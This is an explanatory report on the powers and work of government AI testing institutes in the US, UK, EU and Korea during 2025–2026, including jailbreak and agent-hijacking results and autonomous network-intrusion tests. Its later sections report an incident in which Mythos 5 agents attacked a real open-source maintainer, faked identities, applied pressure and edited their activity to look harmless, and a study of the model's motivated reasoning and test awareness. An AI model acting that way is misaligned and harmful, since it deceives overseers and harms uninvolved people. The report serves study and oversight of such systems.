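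If a company refuses to let UK AISI test a model before release, the institute can ask again and tell ministers. Ministers can criticise the company publicly or propose a law, but no existing AI law lets them demand the model or delay its launch. Once the model is released, the institute can test the public version as any customer could, but not a version without safeguards. Other British regulators can act if the product breaks rules they already enforce, such as those on personal data, but refusing a test does not break those rules.

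CAISI, in Washington, also cannot require the developer to let it test the model, even if the developer has signed an access agreement. Other parts of the federal government control purchasing and exports, but CAISI cannot use those powers itself. California law imposes the most specific duties, requiring the company to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If the company's safety framework promised a government test and the company skipped it, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company had promised no such test, it would only have to be truthful about who had evaluated the model.

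If a company refuses to give South Korea's institute a copy of its model, the institute can offer help and report the refusal to the science ministry, but the refusal does not breach the AI Basic Act. If the model meets the decree's conditions, the ministry can ask for the risk assessment that Article 32 requires. A company that fails to produce one can face an investigation and an order to correct the breach, then a fine of up to 30 million won if it ignores the order, but none of these steps gives the institute the model. During the grace period, the ministry would probably start with guidance.

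The European Commission has much stronger powers, but it may not be able to use them before the launch. A company can lawfully refuse an informal request for testing in the EU too. The AI Office would first check whether the company had notified it of the model and, if the company had signed the code, whether it had sent its report. The Office could then request information under Article 91 and, if the answers were insufficient, consult the AI Board and demand access under Article 92. Two weeks is very little time for all this, and the company might argue that the Act does not allow the Commission to evaluate a model that is not yet on the market. An interim order could keep the model off the EU market, but only if there were urgent grounds and evidence of a breach.

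That argument about timing no longer applies once the model is released in the EU. The Commission can set a deadline for access, ask for the weights and appoint its own experts. If the developer still refuses, it risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also separately require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer could avoid most of this by not offering the model in the EU, but it would then lose that market.

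## The United States institute, 2025 to 2026

The American institute, unlike the European Commission, cannot demand access to a frontier model. In June 2026 its parent department pushed Anthropic into switching off two models worldwide, using export law that the institute has no authority to apply. By then the institute's first director had left, its name had changed, and the executive order behind its first tasks had been revoked.

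### A new mandate

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it by its own decision and Congress had funded it. NIST had finished most of the guidance that President Biden had ordered, since the main deadlines fell in 2024. The institute now had no presidential instructions, and it soon had no director after Elizabeth Kelly resigned.

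At the Paris summit three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He also objected to foreign rules that burden American technology companies. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new list of tasks, one of which echoed Vance's complaint. The tasks have barely changed since, though the body's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists them with "SI" in place of "AI". The table compares these tasks with the institute's earlier work, as the Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and as it developed in 2024.

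| Subject | 2023 to 2024 | Since June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation to companies | Testing and research under voluntary agreements | The same, and industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government |
| Guidance and standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards |
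| Risks | Emerging risks and known impacts of AI | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Their capabilities, adoption and security flaws, foreign influence through them, and the state of international competition |
| Other agencies | A joint taskforce on national security risks, from November 2024 | Shared methods and tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
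| Work abroad | Cooperation with other institutes, and the first chair of the Network | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and ensuring American dominance of international standards |

The institute still signs voluntary agreements, tests models before release and writes guidance. Its mandate covers a narrower range of risks, though, and the word "demonstrable" probably matters most here. In June 2025 there was already evidence that models could help hackers, while the loss of human control over an AI system was still mostly a prediction. The mandate does not require the institute to study loss of control, but the words "such as" allow it to. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real companies, make it much easier to call that risk demonstrable.

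Guarding against foreign regulation is an odd task for a testing body. The EU has the strictest rules for American developers, and the EU AI Office, which enforces them, belongs to the Network, as does the American institute. The same American officials could help design a test and then have to argue against a regulator's use of it. There is no public record of this happening, but the possibility gives other members a reason to wonder whose interests the institute represents when it proposes a method.

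### Four assessments of Chinese models

The institute's most visible work came from its new task of assessing foreign models. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump directed it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. It published four main assessments over the next year. The table compares each model's results on a test of hacking skills with those of the best American model in the same assessment.

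| Model | Published | Hacking test | Chinese model | Best American model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 71% |

For the first assessment, the institute ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Security was the Chinese models' weakest area, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.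 In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The institute also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick announced the results by saying "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The security figures give businesses a good reason to be careful with these models, but they support Lutnick's broader claim much less well, because a later Chinese model did better.

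NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93.1% on one set of maths problems, higher than every American model in the comparison, including GPT-5 at 91.8%. Its censorship varied greatly by language, and it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but 7% when asked in English. Few people were using it, and in its first month it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had in the same period.

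### How the institute measures a lag in months

In the 2026 assessments, the institute estimated how far a Chinese model was behind the American frontier. It borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which uses a set of exam results to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

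*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. The institute then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* scored that model at about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in time, the institute matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with an older American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

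DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The institute's figure is more credible because the institute chose its benchmarks before seeing results and kept some private so that developers could not train on them, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. Still, the gap between models varies widely by subject, which a single ability score does not show. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. A benchmark list with more science and less software would have produced a shorter lag.

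In 2025 the institute reported that a comparable American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model. By May 2026, however, it had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the institute completed its assessment on 8 July. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The four-month gap in hacking broadly matches UK AISI's own estimate.

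In its full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI says the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software, in which testers didn't say that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, but automated attacks tailored to the model succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models.

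All these safeguard results are a best case, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and train it to stop refusing. Its safeguards protect at most against attackers who don't make that effort. The capability scores matter more for national security, and the institute reported that the Chinese model was a few months behind on those and improving.

### The agreements of May 2026

The institute still depended on companies for access to unreleased American models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, which the institute had since renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

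NIST said in the announcement that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the institute convenes.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where a tester can ask a model about a real weapon and compare the answer with what the government knows. In 2023, by contrast, the British testers agreed to keep classified information out of their tests.

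NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It mentioned no minimum testing period and no procedure for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous. Only a small fraction of the 40 evaluations became public, and the assessments published under the new mandate mainly covered Chinese models. American customers could therefore learn more from the institute about GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, than about the models most Americans use.

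### Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later Trump gave the leading role in testing models for hacking ability to other agencies. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 sets out a voluntary process:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
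2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offers three days has still taken part. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch.

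The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are responsible for designing this process. They must consult NIST and several White House officials. The NSA director decides which models are covered, but NIST is not among those to be consulted on that decision. The order does not mention the institute.

There are reasonable grounds for this, since the NSA has hackers with security clearances and knows which attacks would work against American systems, while the institute's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. But the process covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking. Tests for biological weapons risks still depend on the institute's own agreements.

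The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, they create a target for spies.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use the section to make the voluntary process compulsory. The government can still use its existing powers under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

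### The Anthropic export-control case

On 12 June 2026, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which had recently released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The rule applied anywhere in the world, including to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched off both models for everyone.

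Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that certain exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department had never before used one against every foreigner in the world.

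The legal basis was also new. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

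Mayer Brown points out two difficulties with the order. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled, arguing partly that it went beyond what the law allows.

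On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and had committed to working with the government on protocols and releases, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. In mid-July S&P Global (2026) described the controls as temporary and said the department had partly reversed them after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

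### Two accounts of the case

The administration says that Amazon warned it about a way to jailbreak the models, and that Anthropic failed to take the problem seriously. The jailbreak reportedly let users access hacking abilities that the safeguards should have blocked, including finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In July, members of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and "was based on our evaluation of the risks".

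Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". In its view, this order met neither condition. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out, since the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.

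Outsiders cannot settle this, because the government did not publish the letter or its evidence. Anthropic is right that jailbreaks are common, as the British and American tests of 2024 showed. But the same jailbreak does more damage on a more capable model. In the institute's GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of building attacks on browser software, and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, a weakness that was tolerable in another company's model could have been serious in Mythos 5.

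Several members of Congress objected to the method. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, was concerned about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and said it did not need such a review.

### What the institute did in the case

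Kessler was also asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis. He answered that assessment is the job of the institute, another part of the Commerce Department. His answer suggests that the institute's work informed the decision, but he did not say that the institute had tested the reported jailbreak before Lutnick sent the first letter.

The institute's part in checking the fix is also uncertain. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong people, and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. The institute was the obvious part of the department to test whether the jailbreak still worked, but in the published passages of the letter Lutnick credits the department as a whole. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

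The legal force came entirely from export law. Congress has given Lutnick's department power over exports, and any findings from the institute mattered only because he chose to use that power.

Export law is also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous release. It restricts access by foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models under the order only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A company that checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, including American criminals. Export law would not help with a model that a company used only inside its American offices, with American staff.

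The case still changed what "voluntary" means for American developers. A Democratic congressman, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the process in Trump's June order. On 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a "short-term step". Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

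Such a threat probably makes companies more willing to share models with the government. It may also make them less open with the institute, because a weakness they disclose to its testers could reach the officials who write export-control letters.

### Directors, and an unpublished framework

The institute had little stable leadership during this period. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and then resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

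Agencies had until 1 August to complete the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. On 3 August the White House said that the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not release the framework or say what measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

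Some secrecy is justified, because a developer or foreign government that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. The US government could still have published the length of the reviews, the names of the companies taking part and what happens after a bad result, since none of this would help anyone cheat.

### The September accord and another new name

On 29 September 2026 Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with them. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to:

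- set up "robust internal controls"
- work with an independent external auditor, who would assess whether those controls worked
- create a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports

The controls include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment, and giving the responsible staff enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other". He also said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they were so complex.

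The institute had been doing that for two years, but none of the reported terms gives it a role. An external auditor has some advantages, including more staff if the company pays for them, and perhaps more time. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and a private firm has no access to classified knowledge about weapons. Amodei said after the meeting that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

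Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

The institute got its latest name, CAISSI, in the same week. Robles also covered an executive order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. By the next day, NIST's general AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, so the change did not limit the institute to systems more capable than people.

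Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff. Its four leaders come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, and none comes from the Commerce Department.

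### Reporting to the White House

In early November the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

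Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the institute could benefit from being closer to the president, which might bring it influence and money. It needs more money, because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, in a country with most of the world's frontier developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more funding and support.

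No published evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding. The assessments of Chinese models give some reason to think that the staff reported what they measured, because some results did not support Lutnick's 2025 declaration that American AI dominated. The institute later reported that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

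But those reports came out before the new arrangement. An institute without a statute has little protection against that arrangement, and an acting director who also runs NIST has less time to defend the staff. Bills in Congress would give the institute a basis in law, but until one passes, its independence depends mostly on the restraint of the officials above it.

### When publication stopped

The last assessment the institute is known to have published on its own, of GLM-5.2, appeared on 17 July 2026. News of Fall's resignation followed three days later. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, so they probably stopped in the second half of July. This was before the September accord and the new name, and apparently before the new reporting line to the White House.

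The government has given no public reason. Fall's departure may have left nobody willing to approve a release. The classified process under Trump's June order may also have made officials more reluctant to publish anything about hacking, which was central to the earlier reports. Both explanations fit the timing, but there is no direct evidence for either.

The institute had not resumed publishing assessments by late November, when the latest news item on its page was still the one on GLM-5.2. It did release draft guidance on uplift that month, and UK AISI had published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3.

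## The United Kingdom institute, 2025 to 2026

UK AISI kept publishing its findings after its American counterpart stopped. Between February 2025 and December 2026, it also changed its name, moved to another part of government, and ran a test in which AI agents attacked people who were not involved in the test.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

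The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also wrote that the government could not ignore risks that come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them.

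Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", while eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. eWeek has a point about the written remit, because the 2023 founding paper included AI's effects on society. But the institute's published work mostly supports Kyle. None of the posts that UK AISI lists from the year before the renaming has bias as its stated subject, so ministers probably dropped little existing work.

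The institute also continued its research on AI's effects on society. It studied whether chatbots misinform voters (September 2025), why models give users the answers they want to hear (April 2026), and whether models disclose that they are AI when asked (June 2026). In February 2026 it published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, a topic that is hard to classify as security.

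The institute also continued to work on loss of control. In April 2025 it released a benchmark for signs that a model can copy itself, and a year later it reported on whether models would sabotage safety research. These publications show that the institute, despite the word "security" in its name, did not study only threats from hackers and terrorists, though they can't show which projects it decided not to start.

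### Money, staff and teams

Public figures for the institute's budget are old or indirect. CSIS's sources put it at about £50 million a year in late 2024. The American institute's $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British one, which suggests that the British institute now spends around $80 million, probably a little more than in 2024.

Staff numbers are also unclear. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has grown since. The UK government (2025) called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

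The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as intended. By February 2026 the project had £27 million from the institute and its partners, and had chosen its first 60 grants.

The labels on the institute's publications give a fair picture of its research teams:

- Cyber and Autonomous Systems measures hacking ability and how long agents can work without help.
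- Chem-Bio studies chemical and biological risks. In October 2026 the institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.
- Red Team attacks developers' safeguards and tests whether models act against their users' intentions.
- Control looks for ways to supervise agents that might be trying to cause harm.
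- Model Transparency studies whether people will still be able to oversee AI systems as they improve.
- Human Influence covers persuasion, flattery and how people relate to chatbots.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute, AI strategy and getting the civil service to use AI among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve him directly. It contains a new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

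The government announced the institute's transfer as part of its plans for this new office, but both the government and the institute name the Cabinet Office as the institute's new home. Either way, the institute is now much closer to the prime minister. Penketh reports for BCS, the professional body for computing, that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, also attends cabinet.

Ministers already controlled the institute, but a serious finding can now reach the prime minister through fewer officials, which would help if several departments had to respond.

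The move also makes a conflict of interest more awkward. The Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption across the civil service, so a bad result for a widely used model could embarrass the institute's own department. The science ministry had the same problem on a smaller scale. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services. There is no public evidence that ministers have suppressed a finding. Since the move, the institute has published unflattering reports, including one about its own work.

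The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the reorganisation for other reasons. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the old department could consider AI alongside digital policy and other technologies. The AI minister's responsibilities now cover two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service.

### What the institute can find out by consent

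Some companies give the institute access to models without safeguards and to models' full written reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. In July 2026 the institute published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, tests it could run only by invitation.

*Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025. The institute can also apply the same tests to rival companies' models over several years, which no developer could easily do. It uses such tests to estimate how fast hacking ability is growing. It gives models tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled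 every eight months, or grew almost threefold in a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Two models released later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the faster trend. The institute warns that such measurements predict performance only roughly, because models fail some tasks that people find quick and pass others that people find hard.

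The institute can't insist on access to a complete set of models. In September 2026 it temporarily lost early access at the White House's request. So far, it has reported results on its hardest hacking test for only one company's models.

### Zero Energy

That test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency.

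The hardest of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

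The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, an attacker with an unprotected copy could afford to try many targets.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had planned. The result is therefore little guide to what a customer could do with the public version. It is still strong evidence of a jump in ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

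The test also provided an outside check on OpenAI's risk rating. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI later released the model as its first to reach the Critical threshold.

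The evidence in September was mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model could seriously threaten real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was a hardened target, though it was simulated and undefended. UK AISI concluded that its results supported the Critical rating OpenAI had already given both models.

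### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

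In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Some agents also found messages that other agents had left online and began to cooperate, although the institute was running them separately.

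The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved.

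No agent broke out of its test environment, because the institute had given them all the internet. It accepted blame for several decisions:

- It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.
- In some runs, its faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

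The last fault does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some behaved the same way with correct instructions. Still, the software developer Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once testers had combined open internet access with disabled filters. He was surprised, however, that an institute specialising in dangerous models had no network restrictions on the test.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. It also began scanning about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

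### Why the model attacked

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour. The institute summarised its findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026). The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tests the defence that the model sincerely believed the people it targeted were part of the exercise, as its use of the word "personas" for them might suggest.

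The researchers took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In separate trials, they asked it directly about the situation. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But in the simulation, it attacked in every trial even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

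More information about the target therefore made little difference to what the model did, although a direct order usually worked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding excuses to continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the convenient conclusion that the target was simulated.

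Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked after saying, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, though this may not be entirely due to better character, since the model also seemed more aware that it might be in a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

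Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could easily have blamed the institute's set-up, and the institute could have blamed the model, but each admitted failings of its own, which makes both accounts more credible. The replays support the view that something was wrong with the model, and the open internet connection explains why real people had to deal with its conduct.

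### Who oversees the tester

The institute investigated its own failure with help from Anthropic, whose model was involved. The two shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Working together was sensible because Anthropic knows its model best, but the institute also needs Anthropic's consent to test the company's next model.

The institute asked METR, an independent research lab, for an outside review. In August the two were still working out the scope, and by the time Järviniemi and colleagues published their study, the institute was giving METR the transcripts and other access. Anthropic also arranged for METR to review four separate incidents of its own, in which Anthropic says a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet during tests. Much like the institute in its dealings with AI companies, METR can examine what the institute agrees to show it but has no legal power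 to demand more.

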